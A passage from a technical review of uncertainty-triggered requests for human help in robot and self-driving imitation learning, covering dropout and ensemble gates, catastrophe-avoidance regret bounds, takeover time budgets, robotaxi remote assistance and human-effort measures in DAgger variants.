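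Keller and colleagues also tested whether the scores can decide when to hand over control. They gave the most uncertain scenes to a second robot policy with broader training, which succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with about 50% for the first. They then measured the gain in each scene, which is the second policy's success rate minus the first's. This gain corresponds to p_L − p_H in the cost rule for handovers, so a score does well on this test if it finds scenes where help makes a difference, rather than scenes that are hard for both policies.

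Choosing scenes at random scores 0, and choosing them with perfect hindsight scores 1. After ten rounds of training, disagreement scored 0.31 when it could choose among all the tasks but 0.07 when it had to choose the same share of scenes within each task. With the same restriction, the best distance measure fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Ranking the scenes by the gain in a single trial of each policy scored 0.27 within tasks, higher than any of the uncertainty measures.

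These scores used only the first image of each run, so they were not live gates. A gate that watches the whole run can react when a cup slips, and some of the detectors in the previous comparisons watched whole runs. But those comparisons pooled several tasks, so part of the detectors' success may come from telling hard tasks from easy ones. UAIL's dropout score has the same ambiguity because it was higher in right turns.

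Keller and colleagues found that uncertainty is much better at detecting a change in the input. When they strongly reworded an instruction without changing the correct movements, network disagreement separated the new scenes from the originals with an area under the curve of 0.95. A gate using this score would therefore trigger a request for help on new wording whether or not the robot could still do the task.

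### What could be guaranteed

A learner that may ask for help could, in principle, have a mathematical guarantee against disaster. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines what this would require. At each of T steps, the learner receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who plays the role of the expert. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, but the learner never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities over all steps is the chance of surviving the whole run.

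The learner's *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps with a request to approach zero as T grows, so that the learner becomes almost as safe as the mentor and rarely asks for help.

Their main assumption is *local generalization*: an action that the mentor took in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's action in the present one. Formally, if x and x′ are two inputs, then using the mentor's action for x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

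L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. The earlier obstacle can satisfy this even where the expert switches from passing on the left to passing on the right, because both actions are safe there.

Local generalization alone does not make it safe to request help rarely. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps with a request goes to zero, the regret goes to 1 in the worst case, meaning the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. Their proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that a request in one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner has to guess in most sections, and the small risks from its wrong guesses accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

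For example, suppose there are 10,000 steps, 1,000 sections and 100 requests, with L = 1. The learner guesses in at least 900 sections and is wrong on about 4,500 steps. In their construction, the average risk of a wrong step is 1/(4 × 1,000), or 0.00025, so the learner has about a 32% chance of surviving. With a million steps, 31,623 sections and 1,000 requests, the learner asks a tenth as often and each mistake is over 30 times less risky, but its chance of surviving falls to about 2%.

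A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a sufficiently simple pattern. The learner must know a class of possible policies that contains the mentor's, and this class must be limited in how many arbitrary combinations of inputs and actions it can reproduce. (The formal conditions are a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with inputs that are not too concentrated in any small region.) The algorithm then works as follows:

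1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. On a small random share of steps, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the candidates that would have acted differently.
3. On the other steps, it looks for the most similar stored input at which the mentor took the action it now proposes. If even that input is too far away, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
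4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The weights keep the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the risk of each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the share of steps with requests for help then go to zero.

The distance check can catch a confident failure. Suppose a learner is about to turn into the gap between the lorries too early. Its training data include many similar states, so its dropout spread is low. But the expert never turned in from there, so the data contain no nearby example of the proposed action, and the check triggers a request for help. The algorithm therefore has to check both whether the state is familiar and whether the proposed action is familiar in that state.

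Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector of unfamiliar inputs could supply the distance. A dropout gate lacks most of what the proof relies on, though a dropout score might seem suitable as the detector.

| Condition in the proof | Ordinary dropout gate |
|---|---|
| The score grows with distance from stored inputs | Spread can be low far from the data |
| The check considers what the mentor did nearby | The spread ignores the expert's actions |
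| Some requests happen at random | Requests depend only on the score |
| There is a finite set of actions | Steering and throttle are continuous |
| A known, limited class contains the mentor's policy | Nobody knows whether the network can reproduce the expert |
| The mentor's action takes effect at once | A person needs time to take over |

An engineer could add random requests and divide the steering range into steps, but meeting the first two conditions would require a different score. Replacing the gate would not determine whether local generalization holds, because that depends on the task and on how the system represents its inputs. For example, two camera images may differ in only a few pixels, yet one contains a distant pedestrian. The images would be nearly identical by an ordinary measure of image distance, but a representation that gives more weight to pedestrians might separate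 them.

Even if a gate met every condition, the bounds would give little practical assurance for inputs with many dimensions. With n dimensions, the bound on regret shrinks with run length T in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving the bound takes a run about 32 times as long for two dimensions, such as lane position and heading, and about two million times as long for ten. The bound on the share of steps with requests falls even more slowly. A real system could do much better than these worst-case bounds, but they are too weak to certify a car with a camera.

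The regret also compares the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. If the learner drifts so close to a wall that even the mentor would crash, the mentor's chance of survival falls along with the learner's, and the regret may stay small even though a driver cares about avoiding that position. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a learner can achieve low regret with few requests when its actions irreversibly affect the states it reaches later.

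## Whether the alarm and the human are fast enough

Even a gate that picked out every dangerous state would not prevent accidents if it did so too late for anyone to act. The argument for a dropout alarm therefore needs its third and fourth premises, that the alarm comes early enough and that the person who takes over then does better than the learner would have done. For anything that keeps moving, such as a car, both depend on a time budget:

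sampling + smoothing + alert + takeover + recovery < time to failure.

Sampling time is how long the N dropout passes take, and smoothing time is how long the gate collects scores before it reacts. The alert then has to reach the person. Takeover time runs from the alert to the person's first effective action, and recovery time is how long it takes to complete the manoeuvre that avoids the failure.

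Take an invented case in which a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the alert is instantaneous.

| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 passes of 5 ms, one after another | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Smoothing window | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Takeover | 2.5 s | 50 m |
| Total before any recovery | 2.9 s | 58 m |

If the driver then brakes at 6 m/s², the car needs another 33 m to stop, for a total of 91 m. If the learner's uncertainty rises only when an obstacle is 80 m away, the car hits it at about 12 m/s.

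The person accounts for 86% of the 2.9 seconds. Halving the sampling time saves one metre, so faster computing matters only if sampling is much slower than in this example.

### Running the passes faster

Sampling can be that slow. Cui and colleagues took 20 samples per step in UAIL and processed about three frames per second, partly because the driving simulator ran on the same machine. In the earlier illustration of UAIL's summed score, the handover came three steps after the samples began to disagree. At three frames per second, that delay is one second, or 20 m of travel in the invented case.

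The simplest remedy is batching, in which the software copies the camera image N times and runs all the copies through the network in parallel, each with a different mask. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, ran 128 passes in one batch on an ordinary desktop computer and kept up with a simulator that sent six frames per second, so each batch took at most about 0.17 seconds. Running the 128 passes in sequence at 5 ms each would take 0.64 seconds.

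More recently measured times are even shorter. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports times for dropout and ensembles on a desktop computer's eight-core processor, without using its graphics card.

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 46.9 ms |
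| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 17.7 ms |

At these speeds, sampling takes up a negligible part of the available time. The five-network ensemble is more than five times as fast as 32 dropout passes, which offsets some of the extra computation needed to train it. Dropout needed 635 MB of memory, compared with 1.37 GB for the 50 networks.

Both studies used small networks, with five convolutional layers followed by a few ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues used a version of the much larger VGG network as their controller. They warn that running the passes one after another takes a long time, and that running them in parallel is difficult when a network has many weights.

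Using dropout only in the last layers can save time in a larger network, because the early layers then give the same output for every mask and need to run only once. If the early layers take 4.5 ms of a 5 ms pass, 20 samples take 4.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 14.5 ms instead of 100 ms. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) describes a driving network built this way, with dropout in three late layers, but doesn't report its speed. However, the early layers contribute nothing to the spread between samples. If they produce the same signals for an unfamiliar object as for an empty road, the masks in later layers can't reveal the difference.

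When dropout is applied only to the inputs to the last layer, the earlier last-layer formula gives the variance in a single pass, without sampling. The formula also removes the sampling noise that can make a gate flicker, so a designer could shorten the smoothing window. When several layers have dropout, software can pass a mean and variance from layer to layer, but the non-linear units between the layers make the result approximate. Neither method corrects the faults of the dropout spread.

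### How early the uncertainty rises

Speeding up the computation doesn't help if the score rises late. Lee and colleagues write that the uncertainty in their simulated rally car rose "far later than would be ideal", even though the car was travelling at only 5 m/s. Their planner still avoided the obstacle, but it updated its commands 40 to 60 times a second, so it could respond within about 25 ms. If a person needed 2.5 seconds to respond, the planner would update 100 to 150 times and the car would travel 12.5 m in that time.

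Lee and colleagues suggest models that carry uncertainty forward into predicted future states. With ordinary dropout, ten masks can all produce the same steering command now even if the road ahead leads somewhere the learner has never been.

Michelmore and colleagues (2018) measured how long before a crash the uncertainty rises. They trained two networks to steer a simulated car at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s). One predicted the steering angle directly, and the other chose among 200 quarter-degree intervals. For the second network, they measured uncertainty with *mutual information*, the part of the entropy that comes from disagreement between dropout passes.

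They first labelled 200 images by hand according to whether holding the predicted steering for roughly three seconds would take the car off the road. Mutual information separated safe images from unsafe ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77. The first network's plain variance, the measure that the simplest dropout gate uses, reached only 0.64, not much better than chance.

They then let the second network drive until it crashed. The next table gives the times for the first five crashes. Its last column is the time of the peak minus the invented 2.9-second budget.

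| Crash | Threshold first crossed | Clearest peak | Left for recovery after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 s before | 3.0 s before | 0.1 s |
| 2 | 7.5 s before | 5.2 s before | 2.3 s |
| 3 | 7.0 s before | 2.7 s before | none |
| 4 | 6.5 s before | 1.2 s before | none |
| 5 | 6.7 s before | 4.5 s before | 1.6 s |

The first crossings look early enough in every case, but they are weak evidence because the false-positive rate was 28% at the thresholds Michelmore and colleagues derived. At six frames per second, an alarm that went off at random on 28% of frames would sound at least once in 86% of one-second stretches, so it too would nearly always sound several seconds before a crash. The 86% figure would be lower for a real gate because scores in neighbouring frames are similar. The peaks are more convincing, but a live gate can't recognise a peak until the score has started to fall.

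Mutual information was most informative three seconds before a crash, when it flagged 73% of crashes. Michelmore and colleagues think three seconds may be enough time to act appropriately. That may be true at 15 mph (6.7 m/s), but they left higher speeds for future work. If the score rises when something comes into view at a fixed distance, a 3.5-second warning at 6.7 m/s shrinks to about 1.2 seconds at 20 m/s.

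Grewal and colleagues used a much larger set of 265 failures at up to 30 mph, taken from simulated drives in bad weather and from deliberately flawed driving networks in good weather. They set the thresholds using scores from normal driving. The table compares 32-pass dropout with the five-network ensemble, with results averaged over the three groups of tests.

| Time before failure | Dropout: failures caught | Dropout: alarms warranted | Ensemble: failures caught | Ensemble: alarms warranted |
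|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 98% | 39% | 100% | 81% |
| 2 s | 95% | 38% | 97% | 81% |
| 3 s | 83% | 34% | 84% | 71% |

Dropout caught almost as many failures as the ensemble, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. That share would be larger on a road where failures are rarer than in these tests. Using 64 or 128 passes instead of 32 did not help, so sampling noise was not the main cause of the false alarms.

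The last row matters most for a human driver, because the rows above it leave less than the 2.9-second budget. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator reporting that three seconds are enough to avoid a failure at 30 mph. With a 2.5-second takeover, though, only a tenth of a second remains for the recovery.

Detection also varied widely around the 83% average. Three seconds before a failure, dropout caught 96% of the failures in extreme weather but 63% in moderate rain, fog or snow. This fits the small-network experiments in which the spread stayed low near the training data. Conditions slightly different from those in training may cause a failure without much warning.

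These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Grewal and colleagues chose the dropout rate, number of passes and threshold that worked best. The scores also appear to come from newly trained networks that processed recordings of other controllers' failures. If so, a high score would show that the car was in an unusual position, which is useful for a monitor, but not that the failing controller could have detected its own mistake.

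UAIL's evaluation is less strict about timing, since every alarm inside its two shorter windows comes less than two seconds before the infraction. A person who needs 2.5 seconds would need an alarm at least eight steps ahead. The windows can reasonably be used to test whether uncertainty and infractions occur together, but not whether a driver could prevent the infraction.

### What the driver adds

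None of these experiments timed a person who was doing something else when the alarm sounded. Lee and colleagues used a program in place of a person, Grewal and colleagues analysed recordings, and Michelmore and colleagues let the car crash. The drivers who tested UAIL had to keep steering, so they were already watching the road with their hands on the wheel. UAIL's lower infraction rate may not carry over to a driver who has looked away.

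Takeover times also vary between drivers, and 2.5 seconds is only one point in the range. Suppose that half of all drivers take over within 2.5 seconds, one in ten needs more than 4.2 seconds, and one in a hundred needs more than 6.3. (These invented figures follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses.) Planning for the median would leave half of these drivers too little time. Allowing enough time for 99% of them requires 6.7 seconds, including sampling and smoothing, during which a car at 20 m/s travels about 135 m.

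A warning three seconds before failure leaves the driver 2.6 seconds to act after sampling and smoothing, and about 54% of these drivers would have acted in that time. If the alarm catches 83% of failures at that point, as dropout did in Grewal and colleagues' tests, and detection is independent of the driver's reaction time, a person takes control before 45% of the failures. If recovery takes half a second, this falls to about 27%, so an alarm with a high detection rate may prevent only a modest number of accidents.

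False alarms can further reduce the share of failures before which a person is in control. In the earlier base-rate example, fewer than 2% of alarms were warranted, so a driver who has learned this has good reason to look before acting. If looking adds one second, only 13% of the drivers in the example act within 2.6 seconds. Suppose an engineer lowers the threshold so that the alarm catches 95% of failures instead of 83%, and the extra false alarms cause this delay. A person would then be in control before only about 12% of failures, down from 45%. The actual delay has to be measured, but an engineer can't choose the threshold from recorded scores alone, because the extra false alarms from a lower threshold slow drivers' reactions.

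The first action after a takeover may not be good either. A driver who looks up has to work out how fast the car is going, where the other vehicles are and what set off the alarm. The dropout score doesn't help with the last of these, because it is a single number that doesn't show what in the image caused it. The steering also jumps if control switches immediately while the learner is steering −0.3 and the driver's wheel is centred. Kobayashi's operator could not react in time to an abrupt switch even while giving commands constantly.

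The probability of failure after the human takes over, p_H in the cost rule for handovers, depends on how much time is left. A handover five seconds before a collision may be clearly worthwhile, but with one second left the learner might do better than the human, even though it is uncertain. A late alarm can make matters worse if it takes control away from a learner that was about to brake.

### Slowing down while waiting

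The car can slow down before anyone answers the alarm. The next table compares three responses in the invented case, all starting 0.4 seconds after the uncertainty rises.

| Response | Distance to a stop |
|---|---|
| Keep the speed until the driver takes over and brakes at 6 m/s² | 91 m |
| Brake gently at 3 m/s², with no driver at all | 75 m |
| Brake gently, then at 6 m/s² once the driver takes over | 62 m |

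Gentle automatic braking stops the car in a shorter distance than hard braking by a person who starts 2.5 seconds later. It would keep the car from hitting the obstacle at 80 m whether or not the driver responds.

Michelmore and colleagues' 2019 paper builds a gate on this idea, with a response that becomes stronger as the network becomes less certain. The network chooses a steering interval, and its *decision confidence* is the probability that a network drawn at random from the approximate posterior would steer within a small distance of that choice. This resembles the share in DropoutDAgger, except that the comparison is with the learner's own action, so it needs no expert. The system then responds as follows:

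- If the confidence is at least 0.7 but mutual information is above 0.45, the car slows down.
- If the confidence is between 0.6 and 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator.
- If the confidence is below 0.6, the car brakes and tells the operator to take over.

In a CARLA simulator test, the car faced an obstacle 40 m ahead in conditions that the network had not trained on. The estimated probability of a safe run was 0.00 without the gate and 0.90 with it, each with an error margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car drove safely and never stopped for human help.

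The improvement is large, but the paper reports it for variational inference with normally distributed weights, not for dropout. It tests the dropout version without the gate, on a roundabout. That version was perfectly safe in the training conditions, but its overall safety fell to 0.58 when the tests included rain. The paper doesn't report whether the gate would have stopped the car. The obstacle test also doesn't involve a human response time, because the car becomes safe by braking and the operator only has to get it moving again.

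Confidence thresholds this close together require many samples. Michelmore and colleagues give a bound according to which

N > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

passes keep the error of an estimated probability below θ, except with probability γ. To get within 0.05 of the true confidence 95% of the time, the gate needs 738 passes. At 5 ms each in sequence, that takes 3.7 seconds, longer than the rest of the budget. Twenty passes guarantee only an error below 0.30, three times the distance between the two thresholds. The bound covers the worst case, and the typical error of 20 passes at a true confidence of 0.65 is about 0.11, but that is still enough to make the car brake when it should only slow down.

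A false alarm also does more harm if it stops the car. Braking for no reason annoys passengers and can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops in a junction or on a railway crossing is not safe. A mild slowdown does less harm and still shortens the stopping distance. The driver in the invented case needs 91 m to stop from 20 m/s, but 62 m from 15 m/s. A gate could therefore use a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for requesting a human.

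Pulling over is also difficult for a learner cloned from recordings, because the steering comes from the network whose output the gate has just flagged as unreliable. A safe stop therefore needs another controller that doesn't share the learner's weaknesses, such as a rule-based program with its own sensors. If that fallback can handle any emergency, the human is no longer needed for safety, only to get the car going again.

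Robots that can hold still have a much easier problem. A robot arm folding cloth can wait a minute without harm, so the human's takeover time doesn't count, and only the sampling, smoothing and stopping have to fit into the time to failure. An arm that is carrying something heavy at speed or catching a falling object has a time constraint closer to the car's.

### Remote help for robotaxis

Companies that run driverless vehicles have had to decide what remote staff can do in the time available when a vehicle requests help. The companies have not made public what triggers these requests, and nothing in their disclosures suggests dropout, but the time limits on the human apply to any trigger.

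In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this practice. Their replies mostly describe systems that don't rely on a quick human answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, writes that if nobody responds, the truck should do something safe by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Its remote staff can advise the truck but can't drive it.

Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The agents don't watch the vehicles continuously, but answer requests that a vehicle sends when a situation is ambiguous. An answer arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", and the vehicle keeps driving while it waits. At 20 m/s, it would travel 60 m in three seconds. Waymo says that the requests are not designed for real-time collision avoidance, and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority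 of them before an agent answers. An unnecessary request does little harm if the vehicle can carry on in the meantime, whereas a gate that hands over the steering interrupts the person every time it triggers.

The transmission delay is a small part of those seconds. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 3 m and 5 m in those times. The delay matters more if the person steers remotely, because every correction is then based on an old image.

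Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely, but only as a last resort. The car must be stopped before they take control, and its software limits them to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels 13 m in the 2.9 seconds of the hypothetical budget, compared with 58 m at 20 m/s. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven companies refused to reveal how often their vehicles need human help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported the refusal. Waymo argues that the number of requests would give competitors insight into its engineering and is not material to judging the driving system, but it says that requests per mile have fallen over time.

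Waymo's staffing levels give only a rough upper limit on how often its vehicles request help. The vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If each request took 30 seconds to answer and the agents were never idle, they could handle about one request every three miles. Without the actual rate, nobody outside the company can tell whether the vehicles rarely need help or fail to request it when they should.

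Senator Edward J. Markey's office doubts that the delays are harmless. The companies reported average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500 at May Mobility, and no federal standard limits them. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research has established a limit for remote advice. It also points out that pulling over when the connection fails works only if the vehicle can do so without guidance. The office has announced legislation that would set standards for delay and staff qualifications and require companies to report.

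Human help can be wrong as well as late. The office's report describes a federal investigation into a Waymo vehicle that asked a remote agent for help, received incorrect information and, acting on it, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. Yet the companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office asks whether a slow connection had left the agent with an outdated view, but the report doesn't establish this.

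Koopman, a critic of the industry's claims, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. The same standard suits a dropout gate. Applying it would mean counting the failures of the whole system, with real people answering real alarms, and comparing them with the failures of the learned controller alone.

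## How much human effort the gate saves

Supporters of dropout gates claim that the gates save human effort as well as prevent accidents. Papers often call this saving "sample efficiency", which can refer to the number of states the expert labels, the minutes a person spends in control, the minutes spent watching, the number of handovers, or the number of steps the learner runs. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

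### One session, five measures

Suppose three methods train the same robot arm to the same success rate. In one, a person watches the arm and takes over at will. The other two use gates, one of which triggers many short interventions and the other a few long ones. The arm takes ten actions per second, and every human action becomes a label. All the figures are invented.

| | Person watches | Gate, short interventions | Gate, long interventions |
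|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 60 min | 90 min | 120 min |
| Handovers | 10 | 60 | 8 |
| Human control | 5 min | 4 min | 8 min |
| Watching | 55 min | 0 | 0 |
| Labels | 3,000 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| Learner steps | 33,000 | 51,600 | 67,200 |

Each method is the most efficient by a different measure. Watching needs the fewest learner steps, which matters on a real robot arm that wears out and breaks things. The gate with short interventions needs the fewest labels, and the gate with long interventions needs the fewest handovers.

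Which gate takes less of the person's time depends on how long switching takes. If switching takes 2 seconds per intervention, the gate with short interventions takes 6 minutes in total and the gate with long ones about 8.3. At 10 seconds, the totals are 14 and 9.3 minutes. The two gates are equal at about 4.6 seconds. In LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues list three burdens of an intervention: the interruption to other work, the time spent switching, and the time spent intervening. Labels and minutes of control measure only the time spent intervening.

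Experiments usually hold one quantity equal across methods and let the others vary. UAIL's drivers spent two hours on each method, whatever the number of handovers. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li and colleagues end each round of training when the expert has supplied a fixed number of corrective steps. That equalizes the number of labels, but one method may collect them in five interventions and another in fifty. The "expert-involved steps" in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* include watching, but they also leave out the effort of switching.

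### Three clips from each failed run

In VR-DAgger, dropout reduces the time a person spends watching. Zurbrügg and colleagues let a simulated robot hand attempt a task with nobody looking on. If the attempt fails, the correction works as follows:

1. For each time step of the failed run, the software computes the variance across 10 dropout passes.
2. It finds the three time steps with the highest variance and cuts a 2-second clip around each.
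3. A person in a virtual-reality headset watches the clips and picks the one that most needs correcting.
4. Starting from that moment, the person controls the robot hand with their own hand until the attempt ends.
5. The correction joins the training data, and the policy retrains after every 50 corrections.

The experiment compared the gate with two other ways of collecting the same number of samples. Every learner started from 50 complete demonstrations. One then received 100 more demonstrations (cloning), another 100 corrections chosen from clips, and a third 100 corrections from a person who watched each failed run in full. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The hard versions had more varied starting positions, and nobody supplied corrections for them.

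| Task | Cloning | Full review | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan onto burner | 50 | 67 | 72 |
| Pan onto burner, hard | 30 | 34 | 36 |
| Drawer | 93 | 97 | 97 |
| Drawer, hard | 79 | 92 | 86 |
| Valve | 98 | 99 | 97 |
| Valve, hard | 84 | 98 | 92 |

Both kinds of correction helped more than extra demonstrations, except on the standard valve task, which all three learners had nearly mastered. Clips averaged 80% and full review 81%. Clips' 5-point lead on the standard pan task could easily be chance, since the standard deviations between training runs were 2.4 and 5.0 points. Clips' 6-point deficits on the hard drawer and valve tasks are less likely to be chance, because the standard deviations there were at most 1.6 points.

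Clips cut the time a person spent on each correction from 20.5 to 12.5 seconds on the pan task, from 17.4 to 9.7 on the drawer and from 19.0 to 10.1 on the valve. On the pan task, that is roughly 40% less, or about 13 minutes saved per 100 corrections. Complete demonstrations were 0.7 to 2.3 seconds quicker than clips.

The source of the saving is unclear. An attempt has a time limit of 8 seconds and three clips take 6 seconds to watch in sequence, so watching less video would save about 2 seconds, but the measured difference is about 8. People who reviewed whole runs may have replayed them or taken longer to decide where to step in. If so, any rule that suggests a few starting points might save as much, even if it doesn't use dropout.

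The results support letting a person correct failures from short clips, but they don't show that dropout is a good way to choose the clips, because the experiment didn't compare them with randomly chosen ones. Three separate clips cover up to 6 of the 8 seconds, so random clips would often contain the mistake too, and the person would still pick the best of the three. Dropout could also select three clips of almost the same moment, if the three highest scores belong to neighbouring time steps.

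VR-DAgger also solves an easier problem than a live gate does. It ranks moments within a finished run, so it needs no threshold, and it doesn't matter if the scale of the spread changes after retraining. It is applied only to runs that have already failed, so it can't raise a false alarm during a good run, but it also doesn't prevent any failures.

Waiting for failures also takes many learner steps once the learner is good. After the first round of corrections, the valve learner failed in about 3% of standard attempts, so collecting 50 more failures would take nearly 1,700 attempts. A simulator can run the attempts in parallel while the person does something else. On a real robot, somebody might have to reset the valve after every attempt, and then the seven minutes saved reviewing those 50 failures would hardly matter. Zurbrügg and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation and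 plan to try it on hardware.

### A budget for interruptions

ThriftyDAgger, by Hoque and colleagues, lets the user set a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot should request help. During the run, the software chooses thresholds for two test scores to match that budget, and the robot requests help if either score is above its threshold.

The first score is *novelty*, the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of five networks, averaged over the components of the action. Dropout variance could replace it. The second is *risk*, defined as 1 − Q, where Q is a separate network's estimate of the probability that the learner will reach the goal if it takes its planned action. The training target for Q is 1 once the robot has reached the goal and 0.9999 times the estimate for the next step before that, so information about success spreads backwards from the goal. The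 risk test can catch familiar states with no room for error, such as a ring wedged against the side of the peg it should slide over. However, it requires a way to detect when the task is complete, which is simple for a ring on a peg but harder for driving.

With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the score that 1% of the learner's visited states exceed, or 50 states out of 5,000. The budget applies to each test separately, so total requests can reach about twice the budget. On the ring task, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk.

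The budget also doesn't limit how long an intervention lasts. The next table covers 10,000 steps of training on the simulated ring task, with a person at a keyboard as the expert. It leaves out the 30 demonstrations that every learner started with.

| | Handovers | Human actions | Attempts completed with help | Success alone after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 48 of 73 | 24% |
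| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 37 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 83 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 76 of 86 | 73% |

Under a budget of 1%, the person was in control for 42% of the steps. ThriftyDAgger trained the best learner, but it used four times as many new labels as LazyDAgger and more than twice as many as HG-DAgger. Better timing may have helped, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of more data.

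The comparison also depends on whether handovers are counted in total or per successful attempt. ThriftyDAgger made two more handovers than LazyDAgger in total, but fewer per successful attempt (0.88 compared with 1.46), which is the measure Hoque and colleagues emphasise. However, it used more human actions per successful attempt (43.6 compared with 13.2). By Hoque and colleagues' formula for burden, ThriftyDAgger was easier on the person only if each handover took at least as long as 52 actions.

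The version without the risk test is closest to a dropout gate. It made 87 handovers and used 936 human actions, and its learner, acting alone, succeeded in 49% of attempts. When the person could still help after training, this version completed 18 of 20 attempts. The full method completed all 20, and a version with only the risk test completed 12. So the uncertainty test alone detected most of the moments when help was needed, at least on this task.

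On a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger were about equal on most measures. ThriftyDAgger made 27 handovers and used 347 human actions, while HG-DAgger made 31 and used 301. Their learners succeeded in 12 and 10 of 15 attempts, respectively. Here the gate saved the human from having to watch the robot.

### What people did with the time they saved

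Hoque and colleagues also measured how much other work people could do. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots, each with its own ring and peg. They played a memory card game until a chime announced a request when using the robot-gated methods, but with HG-DAgger they watched all three robots instead of playing. Everyone tried all four methods in random order, for 350 time steps each.

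| Average per person | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Time in control | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Length of session | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |

With both HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger, there were about 260 seconds in which the person was not controlling a robot. Under HG-DAgger they had to spend that time watching, and under ThriftyDAgger they could play cards. A count of labels or minutes of control would miss this difference entirely. (HG-DAgger's session took longer partly because the computer had to draw all three robots at once.)

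Participants had 34% more free time with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger but found 58% more card pairs, so they also played faster. They found about 7.6 pairs per minute instead of 6.5, perhaps because they lost their place less often. SafeDAgger interrupted participants most, and they complained that its robots repeatedly requested help in nearly the same state. In a questionnaire, they rated SafeDAgger and HG-DAgger as more frustrating than ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger.

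This is better evidence about human effort than any count of queries to a program, but it comes from ten people aged 18 to 37, and the gate used an ensemble and a risk estimate. The task also tolerated delays. A robot that needed help waited its turn, and each human action took about two seconds, which would be too slow for driving a car.

### A dropout gate that consults a program

Shen and colleagues use dropout alone in their scheduler for processor cores, and they report how often the scheduler uses the slower statistical model that its network imitates. At each scheduling decision, the network predicts how much a computing task would gain from moving to another core. They tested the scheduler at five thresholds on a simulated 64-core chip.

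| Threshold | Computing overhead | Temperature violations | Emergency actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% | 0.07% | 7.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 0.09% | 6.1% |
| 0.15 | 0.2% | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| 0.20 | 1.6% | 0.23% | 5.1% |
| 0.30 | 3.2% | 0.92% | 4.8% |

At the recommended threshold of 0.15, the scheduler made 0.12 queries per scheduling period, or about one every eight periods. Querying more often didn't reduce violations further, but doubling the threshold made them 13 times as common.

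Consulting the model every time would have raised accuracy slightly, from 96.7% to 97.3%, but it would also have raised overhead from 3.2% to 24.6%. A version that never consulted it reached 91.1% accuracy, and its peak temperature was 81.4 °C instead of 75.1 °C. The exact saving is uncertain because the overhead was 3.2% in this comparison but 0.2% in the threshold test.

The queries clearly helped, but Shen and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of random queries, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from using dropout variance to choose them. A separate safeguard also protected the chip by slowing a core down or moving its task when the temperature came close to the limit. These are the emergency actions in the table.

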